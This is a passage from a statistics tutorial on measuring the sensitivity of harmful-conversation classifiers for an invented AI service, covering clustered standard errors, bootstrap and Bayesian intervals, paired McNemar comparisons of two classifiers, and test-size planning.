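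- **Variants of one test case.** Test writers often turn a few ideas into a large test set by changing names and numbers.
- **One reviewer.** A strict reviewer labels more conversations as harmful than a lenient one. *Improving Hand Hygiene Compliance in a Resource-Limited ICU*, a study of hand washing in a hospital, lists repeated observations by the same auditor among the reasons that its margins may be too narrow.

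The usual corrections allow any pattern of dependence within a cluster, but they assume that separate clusters are independent and that the analyst knows which cluster each case belongs to. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide for economists, stresses both assumptions. Two accounts in the same fraud ring should therefore go into one cluster.

### Intracluster correlation and effective sample size

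The intracluster correlation, $\rho$, is the correlation between the outcomes of two cases from the same cluster. If $\rho$ were 0, knowing whether A flagged one conversation in a scheme would not help predict whether it flagged another. If $\rho$ were 1, A would flag either all of a scheme's conversations or none, so each scheme would provide only as much information as a single conversation.

The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate, and the effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would give the same precision. If every cluster has $m$ cases, then

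$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)\rho, \qquad \text{effective sample size} = \frac{n}{\text{design effect}}.$$

The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect, because it is the square root of the variance.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a test that turns each of its school mathematics templates into many problems. Problems from the same template had a correlation of 0.74. For 100 problems made from 10 templates, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74, or 7.7, so they give about as much information as 13 unrelated problems. Across repeated draws of such a test, scores had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, compared with 2.7 for 100 problems from 100 templates. That ratio, 3.5, is larger than the 2.8 the formula predicts because the 100-template tests each used a large share of the available templates, so they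 overlapped and their scores varied less than the formula assumes.

Even a tiny correlation matters in a large cluster. If one reviewer labels 1,000 conversations and the correlation among those labels is 0.01, the design effect is about 11.

### The margin on classifier A's 60%

The service's harms have 1, 5 or 25 conversations, so the formula for equal clusters doesn't apply. A more general method works directly from the data. For each harm, subtract the number of flagged conversations that 60% sensitivity would predict from the number that A flagged. Then square the differences and add them up:

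| Harms | Number of harms | Flagged minus predicted | Squared, per harm | Squared, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation, flagged | 9 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.16 | 1.44 |
| One conversation, not flagged | 21 | 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 | 0.36 | 7.56 |
| Five conversations, four flagged | 5 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Five conversations, three flagged | 2 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five conversations, none flagged | 2 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 9 | 18 |
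| The campaign, all 25 flagged | 1 | 25 − 15 = 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 40 | | | 132 |

The clustered standard error is the square root of that total divided by the number of conversations. With $y_{hi}$ equal to 1 if A flagged conversation $i$ of harm $h$ and 0 if not,

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_h\Big(\sum_i (y_{hi}-p)\Big)^2} = \frac{\sqrt{132}}{100} = 0.115.$$

The standard error is 11.5 points instead of 4.9, and the 95% interval runs from 37% to 83%. If each conversation had been its own cluster, the total would have been 24 instead of 132. The design effect is therefore 132/24, or 5.5, so the 100 conversations give about as much precision as 18 independent ones.

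Averaged over all pairs of conversations from the same harm, A's intracluster correlation is 0.58. Anglin, following the survey statistician Leslie Kish, suggests using the average cluster size in the formula when sizes vary. Here the average is 2.5, which gives a design effect of 1 + 1.5 × 0.58, or 1.9, and a standard error of 6.7 points. That is much too small. The size that works is the average seen from a conversation's position instead of a harm's:

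$$m' = \frac{\sum_h n_h^2}{\sum_h n_h} = \frac{880}{100} = 8.8.$$

The formula gives 5.5 again when 8.8 replaces 2.5. The shortcut makes little difference in Anglin's simulations, where one set of clusters averages 30 texts with a standard deviation of 5, because the two averages for such clusters are close, at 30 and 30.8.

### Leaving out one harm at a time

The campaign supplies 100 of the 132 units of squared deviation, so a simple check is to drop each harm in turn and recalculate:

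| Harm left out | Flagged, of the rest | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation, flagged | 59 of 99 | 59.6% |
| One conversation, not flagged | 60 of 99 | 60.6% |
| Five conversations, four flagged | 56 of 95 | 58.9% |
| Five conversations, three flagged | 57 of 95 | 60.0% |
| Five conversations, none flagged | 60 of 95 | 63.2% |
| The campaign | 35 of 75 | 46.7% |

Leaving out the largest campaign, one of the 40 harms, lowers the result from 60% to 47%. Leaving out any other single harm barely changes it. Any report of the 60% figure should therefore also give the figure without the largest campaign.

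These recalculated figures also give another standard error, known as the jackknife. With $G$ clusters and $p_{(h)}$ for the sensitivity when harm $h$ is left out,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{jackknife}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_h \left(p_{(h)}-p\right)^2}.$$

For A this is 14.4 points. It is larger than 11.5 because the earlier formula compares the campaign with the 60% figure, which the campaign itself helped to raise. MacKinnon and colleagues say that, among the common variants, the jackknife version typically gives the most reliable tests in simulations. It would be the safer choice for A, but with any formula, one campaign is too little data to estimate how often such campaigns occur or how many of them A would catch.

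### A smaller margin for distinct harms

A's sensitivity by distinct harm is 17 of 40, or 42.5%. If the harms are independent, the standard error is √(0.425 × 0.575 / 40), or 7.8 points. This is smaller than the 11.5 points for conversations, even though there are only 40 harms and 100 conversations, because the campaign now counts once. The two standard errors describe different quantities, so the smaller one is not a reason to prefer counting by harm. *Methods for calculating sensitivity and specificity of clustered data* (Genders, Spronk and colleagues, 2012), a tutorial for radiologists, advises choosing the level of reporting based on the clinical decision, much as the service chose its unit based on what its reviewers do.

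Distinct harms can still be dependent. Suppose eight of the nine single-conversation harms that A flagged came from strangers who pasted the same prompt. Most of A's successes on small harms would then come from recognising the same text, and treating those eight as one cluster raises the standard error from 7.8 to 13.3 points.

### Adjusting the variance

Genders and colleagues cover four approaches: analysis at different levels that ignores the correlation, adjustment of the variance, generalised estimating equations and random-effects models. Variance adjustment keeps the ordinary estimate and corrects only its margin, as in the calculation for A. The medical version treats sensitivity as a ratio of two totals that both vary from patient to patient, the lesions found and the lesions present. With $I$ patients, $N_i$ lesions in patient $i$, an average of $\bar N$ lesions and a share $s_i$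 found,

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{I(I-1)}\sum_i\left(\frac{N_i}{\bar N}\right)^2 (s_i-s)^2.$$

This equals the previous formula's variance multiplied by $I/(I-1)$, which for A's 40 harms raises the standard error from 11.5 to 11.6 points.

McCarthy and Guo, in *The Estimation of Sensitivity and Specificity of Clustered Binary Data*, give an example in which scans of 21 heart patients found 40 of their 51 narrowed artery segments. Sensitivity is 78%, and allowing for clustering widens the interval from 67–90% to 65–92%. The design effect is only about 1.5, since no patient had more than four narrowed segments.

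The program printed with the paper mistakenly includes a patient in the sensitivity calculation only if the scan found at least one of that patient's narrowed segments. In the paper's example, it would drop the two patients in whom the scan found none, giving a sensitivity of 40 of 46, or 87%. A service could make the same mistake by building its list of clusters only from accounts with at least one flag.

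Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought clustered standard errors to tests of language models. Many such tests ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into several languages. Miller, who works at Anthropic, calculated both kinds of standard error for some of the company's models:

| Test | What the questions share | Clustered standard error | Naive standard error | Ratio |
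|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 1.34 | 0.44 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 0.51 | 0.46 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | A problem, in several languages | 1.62 | 0.86 | 1.88 |

DROP and RACE-H are both reading tests, but accounting for clustering triples the margin of error on one and hardly changes it on the other, so the correction has to be calculated from the data. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters beside the number of questions. For A, the result would read "60% (standard error 11.5 points; 100 conversations, 40 harms)".

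The method relies on the central limit theorem, under which a sum of many independent quantities roughly follows a bell curve if none of them dominates. It therefore works well with hundreds of clusters of similar size, but badly with only ten or when one cluster outweighs the others.

### Models that reweight the cases

Generalised estimating equations (GEE) estimate the correlation within clusters and weight each case accordingly. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* uses GEE because several news articles may draw on one press release. GEE gives those articles a combined weight somewhere between one independent case, which would be right if they agreed perfectly, and one case per article, which would be right if they were unrelated.

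The reweighting can change the estimate as well as its margin. In the common version, which assumes the same correlation between all cases in a cluster, each conversation in a harm of size $n_h$ gets a weight of

$$\frac{1}{1+(n_h-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho$ held at 0.58, a conversation from the campaign counts about a fifteenth as much as a harm confined to one conversation, and A's estimated sensitivity falls from 60% to 41%. Both figures are valid. The weights that produce the 41% are efficient when a classifier does equally well on clusters of every size, but A does much better on large ones, a pattern statisticians call informative cluster size. A service that wants to know the share of harmful conversations flagged should have GEE treat the cases as independent when it sets the weights, which restores the 60%. It should then use the clustered standard error.

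Random-effects models instead give each harm its own chance of detection. In the logistic version,

$$\log\frac{q_h}{1-q_h} = \beta + u_h, \qquad u_h \sim \text{Normal}(0,\sigma^2),$$

where $q_h$ is the chance that A flags a conversation from harm $h$. The model is useful for asking how much detection varies from one harm to the next, but $\beta$ describes a typical harm rather than the average over all harms. If the typical harm had a 30% chance of a flag and $\sigma$ were 2, the average chance would be about 37%. The data must also contain enough repetition to estimate $\sigma$. Thirty of the service's 40 harms have only one conversation and reveal nothing about how alike conversations within a harm are.

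GEE can also serve as a check on a simpler analysis. *Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm* addresses a problem similar to the service's, since one implanted heart monitor may send many alerts. It calculates its main intervals as if the alerts were independent, because the team had selected them to limit repetition within patients, and it uses a GEE model to check the independence assumption.

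### The cluster bootstrap

Sensitivity at a fixed number of flags raises a further difficulty, because the threshold itself depends on the data. If a second campaign had arrived that week, its conversations would have taken places in the queue and pushed others out. The cluster bootstrap can include this effect. It builds many artificial weeks from the real one and looks at how much the result varies:

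1. Assign every conversation, harmful or harmless, to a cluster. Accounts that take part in the same harm go into one cluster.
2. Draw clusters at random with replacement until there are as many as in the real data. Keep all the conversations in each drawn cluster, with their scores and labels. A cluster drawn twice counts as two separate clusters.
3. Rank the conversations in this artificial week by score and take the top 200, breaking ties at random.
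4. Divide the harmful conversations among those 200 by all the harmful conversations in the artificial week.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

A service that uses a frozen threshold should keep that threshold in step 3 instead of choosing a new top 200. If the labels come from a weighted sample, each conversation keeps its weight.

Drawing single conversations in step 2 would bring back the 4.9-point error, because it would treat the campaign's conversations as unrelated. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes free software for language-model tests that resamples whole clusters, so developers don't have to write that part themselves, though they would still have to add step 3.

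Rutter (1999), in *Methods for Evaluating Mammography Imaging Techniques*, proposed resampling whole patients when a scan covers several parts of the body. Her method draws patients with and without disease separately, which keeps the number of each fixed. That suits a test set with a planned number of harmful cases. On live traffic, the number of harmful cases varies from week to week, so the service should draw all clusters together. Rutter recommends at least 100 draws for a standard error and 1,000 for an interval taken from the percentiles.

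She checked the method in several situations, using 5,000 simulated data sets for each. Where patients had four body sites each and the true specificity (the share of healthy sites correctly left unmarked) was 95%, intervals based on the bootstrap standard error contained the true value 91.2% of the time with 100 patients and 93.6% with 500. Percentile intervals did better. At a true specificity of 50%, coverage was 94.1% with 100 patients. The method is therefore least reliable for rates near 0 or 100%, and useful classifiers have false-positive rates near 0.

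In the bootstrap on A's data, sensitivity depends strongly on how many times the campaign is drawn. The campaign is absent from 36% of the artificial weeks, and sensitivity in those weeks centres on about 47%. It appears once in 37% of them, where sensitivity centres on 60%, and more than once in the rest, where it centres on 68% or higher. If the flags are kept as they were in the real week, the 95% interval is roughly 35% to 77%. Choosing the top 200 again changes the interval only slightly, because 25 extra campaign conversations would displace A's 25 lowest-ranked flags, of which perhaps three are harmful.

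If reviewers read a random sample of unflagged conversations and found no harm, resampling would produce only artificial weeks with no misses, and the interval would run from 100% to 100%. The rule of three gives a sensible limit in that case.

For regression models, MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the wild cluster bootstrap in most cases. It keeps every cluster and randomly either keeps or flips the sign of each cluster's deviation. For A, it would add or subtract the campaign's 10 points each time, so the results would concentrate near 50% and 70%, with fewer near 60%. *Randomization Inference* (2024) notes that, with few clusters, this method appears to need clusters that closely resemble one another. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that the method can fail even with many clusters if cluster totals have very heavy tails, meaning that a rare, very large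 total can outweigh all the others. If fraud campaigns vary in size that much, the service should rely on the leave-one-out figures.

### When there are few clusters

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object to Miller's advice for small tests. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions in which the true result was known and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. Even with 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true result only 92.5% of the time. When the questions were clustered, both the naive and the clustered intervals contained it less than 95% of the time on small data sets.

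Their alternative is a Bayesian model. It assumes that each cluster $h$ has its own success rate $\theta_h$, scattered around an overall rate $\theta$:

$$\theta_h \sim \text{Beta}\big(d\theta,\ d(1-\theta)\big), \qquad Y_h \sim \text{Binomial}(n_h, \theta_h).$$

$Y_h$ is the number of successes in the cluster, and $d$ controls how close the clusters' success rates are to $\theta$. The intracluster correlation in this model is $1/(1+d)$. The calculation draws many pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from broad starting distributions, weights each pair by how well it predicts the data, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted values of $\theta$. Of the methods tested on clustered questions, only this one had the right coverage at every sample size.

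The comparison gives the Bayesian method an advantage, because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same model that the method assumes. They also tried data that matched its starting assumptions less well, and it generally still did no worse than the usual intervals. A more practical problem for A is that the model assumes $\theta$ is unrelated to cluster size, as GEE does, so its answer would be around 40% instead of 60%. The method would be reasonable for estimating the average share of a harm's conversations that A flags, which is 38%, but poor for estimating the share of all harmful conversations that A flags.

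Bowyer and colleagues also say that they know of no readily available non-Bayesian interval for clustered data of this kind. Anglin has since tested one, based on work by survey statisticians in the 1990s. It shrinks the effective sample size a little further, to allow for the small number of clusters, and puts the result into Wilson's formula for a proportion. With $G$ clusters,

$$n^* = \frac{n}{\text{design effect}}\times\left(\frac{1.96}{t_{G-1}}\right)^2,$$

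where $t_{G-1}$ is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom. For A, $t_{39}$ is 2.02 and $n^*$ is 17, which gives an interval from 37% to 79%.

Anglin simulated a classifier that was right 90% of the time on average, with a correlation of about 0.1 between texts by the same person. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, the Agresti-Coull interval, a close relative of the Wilson interval, had 94.7% coverage after this adjustment and 93.0% without the extra shrinkage. A cluster bootstrap had 91.7% coverage, even after Anglin stabilized it by adding an imaginary person with one success and one failure. Also resampling texts within each drawn person raised the bootstrap's coverage to 94.7%, but made the intervals too wide when each person contributed only a few texts.

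With very few clusters, the data cannot supply the missing information. Qiu compared intervals on GSM-Symbolic and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects. Each interval should have contained the true score 95% of the time:

| Test | Source groups | Cases per group | Coverage of the cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 50 templates | 2 | 97% |
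| GSM-Symbolic | 20 templates | 5 | 93% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 10 templates | 10 | 85% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 8 projects | 5 | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4 projects | 10 | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2 projects | 20 | 53% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1 project | 40 | 0% |

With one project, every bootstrap sample is identical and the interval has no width. Qiu's remedy is to take the correlation from other data, such as earlier results on the same test, and multiply the naive margin by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on these concentrated tests. Coverage fell as low as 76% when the score was the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. The invented service could likewise estimate its correlation from a year of harms and apply it to a single week, if the year contained several campaigns.

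Even with many machine labels, an estimate needs enough clusters. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) combines human labels with a model's predictions for frames from broadcasts. Intervals that treated the frames as independent contained the true value in only 25% to 54% of simulations. Intervals that allowed for clustering contained it in 93% to 95% of simulations in every setting but one. In that setting, people had labelled few broadcasts, and the figure was 88%.

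### Wilson and exact intervals for small counts

When cases are independent but few, the ordinary interval fails for a different reason. It is symmetrical around the estimate, so it can run past 100%, and it has no width at all when the classifier catches everything. Wilson's interval avoids both faults:

$$\frac{np+\tfrac12 z^2}{n+z^2} \pm \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{np(1-p)+\tfrac14 z^2}, \qquad z=1.96.$$

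Its effect is close to adding two successes and two failures to the data, which pulls extreme results towards 50%. The exact interval, also known as Clopper-Pearson, includes every true rate that would not make the observed count too surprising. It guarantees at least 95% coverage and is usually wider than necessary. For three results from earlier sections, the intervals are:

| Harms or cases caught | Ordinary | Wilson | Exact |
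|---|---|---|---|
| A's distinct harms, 17 of 40 | 27–58% | 29–58% | 27–59% |
| A's five-conversation harms, 7 of 9 | 51–105% | 45–94% | 40–97% |
| The audit of Ash, 6 of 6 | 100–100% | 61–100% | 54–100% |

The three methods give nearly the same interval at 40 cases and very different ones below 10. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to the exact interval because it is narrower and still has good coverage. The exact interval is better when a service must not overstate what it catches.

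Both methods assume independent cases, so using them on raw conversation counts would repeat the error of treating clustered conversations as independent. For 60 of 100 cases, Wilson's interval runs from 50% to 69%, almost the same as the naive interval. The service should either count distinct harms or use an effective sample size, as in Anglin's adjustment.

### Crossed clusters

Some groupings overlap without one fitting inside the other. For example, one account may use several copied prompts, and one prompt may appear in many accounts. The cautious solution is to put all conversations linked through shared accounts or prompts in the same cluster, but a few popular prompts could then join most of the data into one cluster.

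Economists often use a formula that combines three clustered variances:

$$V = V_{\text{account}} + V_{\text{prompt}} - V_{\text{account and prompt}}.$$

The first term covers pairs of conversations that share an account, and the second covers pairs that share a prompt. Pairs that share both are counted twice, so the third term subtracts them once. The formula needs many accounts and many prompts, and in small samples it can produce a negative variance.

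Conversations are also clustered by reviewer, and each reviewer may handle conversations from many accounts. A service may have only five reviewers, and a variance estimated from five is nearly worthless, for the reason Qiu's results show. The service can limit the problem by assigning conversations to reviewers at random and reporting each reviewer's confirmation rate. In Rutter's simulations, averaging two readers roughly halved the squared error of the estimate. But she assumed that the two were equally accurate, and she warns that real readers almost certainly differ.

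### False flags that arrive in bursts

Clustering also affects the false flags, and with them the reviewers' week. The earlier limit of 175 false flags a week, about three standard deviations above A's average of 140, assumed that the flags were independent. Suppose instead that a typical week has 100 isolated false flags and two bursts of 20, each from a security engineer or a novelist who keeps returning to one alarming subject. If the bursts and the isolated flags arrive at random, the variance of the weekly count is the sum of the squared sizes:

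$$100\times 1^2 + 2\times 20^2 = 900.$$

The standard deviation is then 30 instead of 12, and a count of 175 is only slightly more than one standard deviation above average. Under the same three-standard-deviation rule, the service should wait until the count reaches about 230 before it recalibrates, or it should count the accounts that have a false flag instead of counting individual flags.

The harmful flags are even more uneven because of the campaign. Squaring the number of flagged conversations from each harm and adding the results gives 732, which brings the total variance to 1,632. With a frozen threshold, the weekly total would therefore vary by about 40 either side of 200, compared with 14 if the flags were independent. A team with time to review exactly 200 conversations a week would often face a backlog, even though the threshold flags 200 on average.

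Bursts also weaken confidence in the threshold, because the rank rule for choosing it assumes independent conversations. In this example, clustering multiplies the variance of the false-flag count by 900/140, or 6.4, so 10,000 calibration conversations would provide only as much information as about 1,600 independent ones, fewer than the 2,140 that the rule needs for A. Taking one random conversation from each of 10,000 accounts would avoid most of that loss, but it would give heavy users less weight than they have in the traffic. If their conversations are falsely flagged more often than other users' conversations, the threshold would be too low.

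## Comparing two classifiers and planning the size of a test

A second developer now offers the invented service classifier B. At the same 200 flags a week, B catches fewer harmful conversations than A but more distinct harms:

| | In the week's traffic | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-conversation harms found | 30 | 9 | 12 |
| Five-conversation harms found | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Conversations flagged in the campaign | 25 | 25 | 10 |
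| All harmful conversations flagged | 100 | 60 | 55 |
| Distinct harms found | 40 | 17 | 22 |

A leads by 5 points on conversations, but B leads by 12.5 points on distinct harms. The results differ because of the campaign. Without it, B would also lead on conversations, with 45 out of 75 to A's 35. B looks better for a service that counts distinct harms, but its lead is only five harms and could be due to chance.

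### Testing the difference on the same harms

Both classifiers scored the same week's traffic, so the service can compare them harm by harm:

| | B finds it | B misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finds it | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| A misses it | 8 | 15 | 23 |
| Total | 22 | 18 | 40 |

The 14 harms that both found and the 15 that both missed don't favour either classifier. The evidence is in the 11 discordant harms, which one classifier found and the other missed. If A and B were equally good, each of these would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like a coin toss. With $b$ harms on one side and $c$ on the other, the exact McNemar test gives

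$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{b+c} = \frac{2\,(1+11+55+165)}{2048} = 0.23.$$

Two equally good classifiers would therefore produce a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 about 23% of the time, so one week's data are not enough to show which one is better.

They don't show that the classifiers are equal either. *More Context, Same Budget* (2026), a study of document retrieval, tests for equality by checking whether a 90% interval for the difference lies wholly within 3 points of zero. For A and B, that interval runs from 1 point in A's favour to 26 points in B's favour.

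The exact test is also too cautious. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) calculates how often several versions of the test would wrongly declare a difference in 9,595 scenarios. The intended rate was 5%, but the exact test averaged 2%. The paper recommends the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its error rate did not exceed 5% in any scenario. For A and B, the mid-p value is 0.23 − 0.08 = 0.15.

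If two classifiers disagree on only five harms, an exact paired test gives p = 0.06 even when all five favor the same classifier, so no result could reach the usual 5% level. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) had this problem when it compared AI and human judges on small sets of audio clips. Seven of 48 differences looked significant when it treated the two judges' results as independent, but only two passed the exact paired test, both with splits of 8 to 0.

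Copied prompts weaken this test too. If five of the single-conversation harms that only B found shared one prompt, the split would shrink to 4 to 3.

### What pairing does to the margin

A harm with explicit wording is easy for both classifiers, and a subtle one is hard for both. If A and B had scored different weeks, one might have drawn more easy harms than the other. On the same week, that source of luck largely cancels. With $n$ harms in all, the standard error of the difference is

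$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

which comes to 8.1 points. Treating A and B as separate samples would give 11.1 points. Pairing cuts the variance by 47%, nearly as much as doubling the number of harms would. Miller calls this reduction "free" and recommends reporting the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores.

Pairing sometimes widens the margin of error. When conversations are clustered by harm, pairing raises the standard error of A's 5-point lead from 12.8 points to 15.1, which is the correct figure. This assumes that B flags as many conversations as A in each of the seven middle-sized harms that both found. The increase comes from the campaign, where A did much better than its average and B did worse than its own.

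Two classifiers can differ significantly even when their separate intervals overlap, so the common practice of checking for overlap can miss a difference. Suppose the same pattern repeated exactly over four weeks of traffic, giving 160 harms, of which B alone flagged 32 and A alone flagged 12. A's 95% Wilson interval would run from 35% to 50% and B's from 47% to 63%, but the exact paired test gives p = 0.004. Two 95% intervals of equal width don't overlap only if the estimates differ by more than 3.9 standard errors of a single estimate. A test of two independent samples reaches significance at the 5% level with a difference of 2.8, and a paired test usually needs less.

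For the conversation count, or for lists that compete for places in the queue, the service can use the cluster bootstrap, which keeps both classifiers' scores attached to each cluster it draws. In every artificial week, it picks each classifier's top-200 list and subtracts one sensitivity from the other. The campaign is absent from 36% of these weeks, and in those B leads on conversations by about 13 points. A leads by about 5 points when the campaign appears once and by about 16 when it appears twice.

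A bootstrap can overstate the evidence when the two classifiers disagree on only a few harms. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle email, warns that a bootstrap treats a few results in the same direction as if they were a stable average. If B found four of 40 harms that A missed, and A found none that B missed, the bootstrap interval would exclude zero, because only 1.5% of artificial weeks would contain none of the four. But the exact test gives p = 0.125. *Evaluating AST-Derived Knowledge Graph Retrieval for AIOps Incident Diagnosis in Apache Kafka* (2026) reports both an exact test and a bootstrap that resamples whole groups of related queries, and interprets them together.

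### What reviewers have to read

The McNemar test doesn't use the 15 harms that both classifiers missed, so reviewers need to read only the conversations that at least one classifier flagged. Medical researchers use the same shortcut. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) explains that a trial that verifies only positive results cannot estimate either test's sensitivity, but it can estimate the ratio of the two sensitivities, because the unknown number of diseased people cancels out. Counted by distinct harm, A's sensitivity is 17/22, or 77%, of B's, whether the traffic contained 40 harms or 400.

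Suppose A and B each flag 200 conversations, and 100 of these are on both lists. Reviewers who have read A's flags need to read only 100 more. To compare how many harmful conversations each classifier flagged, they could skip the shared 100, since these add the same number to both totals. They can't skip them when counting distinct harms, because a conversation that only A flagged may belong to a scheme that B caught through a shared conversation.

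*All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) tests more elaborate ways to choose which examples to label when looking for the best of several models. One of them, from 2012, was originally designed to compare two models within a fixed labelling budget.

This shortcut works at a fixed number of flags. Comparing AUROC would require labels for conversations that score far below both thresholds. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* warns that incomplete verification can lead researchers to pick the wrong screening test.

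### How many harms a test needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size. Let $q$ be B's true share of discordant harms and $m$ their number. If the classifiers were equally good, B's observed share would average 0.5 with a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{m}$, so the test declares B better when the share exceeds $0.5 + 1.96\times 0.5/\sqrt m$. To do so 80% of the time, $q$ must lie a further 0.84 of its own standard errors above that line. Solving for $m$ gives

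$$m = \left(\frac{0.98 + 0.84\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{q-0.5}\right)^2.$$

With $q = 8/11$, the service needs 36 discordant harms. In the example week, 11 of 40 harms (27.5%) were discordant, so the service needs about 130 harms to get 36 discordant ones. At 40 new harms a week, collecting them takes a little over three weeks.

Miller's more general formula gives the same 130. It divides the variance of the difference per case by the square of the difference to detect, then multiplies by $(1.96+0.84)^2$. (His own example asks for 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, but it contains a slip. His definitions give a variance of 1/12 there, not 1/9, and about 727 questions.)

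The choice of test also affects the sample size needed. With 36 discordant harms, the mid-p test has 84% power and the exact test has 74%, so the exact test needs about 40 discordant harms, or 145 harms in all. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a smaller penalty for the exact test, about 3 points, in simulations aimed at 80% power.

The 8-to-3 split is itself a noisy estimate, and if B's true lead is smaller, the numbers rise steeply:

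| Split per 11 discordant harms | B's lead in sensitivity | Distinct harms needed | Weeks of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 2 | 17.5 points | 62 | 1.5 |
| 8 to 3 | 12.5 points | 130 | 3.3 |
| 7 to 4 | 7.5 points | 380 | 9 |
| 6 to 5 | 2.5 points | 3,400 | 86 |

The service should therefore size the test to detect the smallest lead that would justify switching, not the lead it observed. If switching is easy and a 2.5-point gain would be welcome, the service may as well use the classifier that is ahead rather than wait 86 weeks for proof.

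Collecting more conversations from the same 40 harms hardly helps. They add no new cases if the service counts distinct harms, and little information if it counts conversations, because conversations within a harm are correlated. If every harm had twice as many conversations, A's 200 harmful conversations would carry as much information as about 19 independent ones, up from 18. A second week with 40 new harms would raise the figure to about 36.

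Running a classifier repeatedly on the same cases has a similar limit. In one of Miller's examples, a model's answers vary from run to run. Two runs per question cut the variance of its score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs could cut it by more than two thirds.

### Test sets with extra harms

A developer who can't wait can collect harms from past months and add them to a sample of ordinary traffic. This enriched test set could contain 130 harms spread over 325 conversations, plus 20,000 harmless conversations. If B flags the same shares of harmful and harmless conversations as it does on the service, it flags about 179 of the harmful ones and 29 of the harmless ones. Its precision is then 86% on the test set, compared with 27.5% on the service, where 55 of its 200 flags are right.

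Weighting the test conversations removes this distortion. Each harmless one stands for 99,900/20,000, or about 5, conversations in a week's traffic, and each harmful one stands for 100/325, or about 0.31. The 29 false flags then count as 145 and the 179 correct ones as 55, which restores the precision of 27.5%. The same weights set each classifier's threshold, which falls where the weights of the conversations ranked above it add up to 200. But weighting also magnifies chance error, so a typical error of about 5 in the 29 false flags becomes an error of about 27 in the weekly total.

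The mix of harms may need weights too. If half of the harms in the set span several conversations, both classifiers will look better than they are, because they find large harms more easily. The developer can measure sensitivity separately for each size of harm and weight each result by that size's share of the service's harms. B's weighted sensitivity is then 0.75 × 40% + 0.225 × 100% + 0.025 × 100%, or 55%.

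Weights can't correct for harms that nobody collected. Suppose A has been running for a year, and the list of past harms comes entirely from its flags. In the example week, A would find all 17 harms on such a list and B only 14, so A would score higher even though it is the worse classifier. Lists built from user complaints, banks' reports or the pooled flags of both classifiers don't favour A in this way.

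### Curves that cross

Classifier A finds more harmful conversations than the loose classifier at 200 flags (60 against 57) but fewer at 400 (65 against 76). *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* gives a simple explanation of how this can happen. Suppose 50 of 100 cases are positive. One classifier puts 20 of the positives at the top, another puts 20 of the negatives at the bottom, and each orders its other 80 cases at random. By symmetry, the two have the same AUROC. Reviewers who read the top 20 cases find 20 positives with the first classifier and an average of 12.5 with the second. If they read the top 80, they find an average of 42.5 with the first and all 50 with the second. The two classifiers do equally well on average when reviewers read 50 cases.

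The ROC curves of different classifiers often cross. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* cites a study of six medical data sets in which no classifier was best at every threshold, and a second study in which one classifier was best at every threshold on only one of ten data sets.

A developer who sees the results before choosing a budget can therefore often find one that favours their preferred classifier. The loose classifier's developer could truthfully report an 11-point lead at 400 flags, which is no use to a service that can read only 200. If many budgets are tried, some will also show an unusually large gap by chance. Even a paired analysis can give different results at different budgets. In Gao's study of alarms, one monitor clearly beat another at a 5% false-alarm budget but not at 10%.

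Fixing the budget in advance removes this freedom. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), a study of AI systems that grade other models' answers, sets its main review budget at 2,222 of 26,710 judgments without looking at the labels that show which judgments are wrong. It also cautions that the numbers of errors found at different budgets are not independent confirmations. The top 200 flags include the top 100, so if B finds more harms than A in the top 100, that lead also counts toward the comparison at 200.

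### Many comparisons

If a developer makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good classifiers, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference at the 5% level is 64%. The calculation is the same as for false alarms over 20 messages. Comparisons of the same classifiers at similar budgets are correlated, which lowers the chance, but it stays above 5%.

Holm's correction limits the chance of any false finding to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the first by the number of comparisons, the second by one fewer, and so on. (No corrected value may be smaller than the one before it.) Suppose the service tests five new prompts against A:

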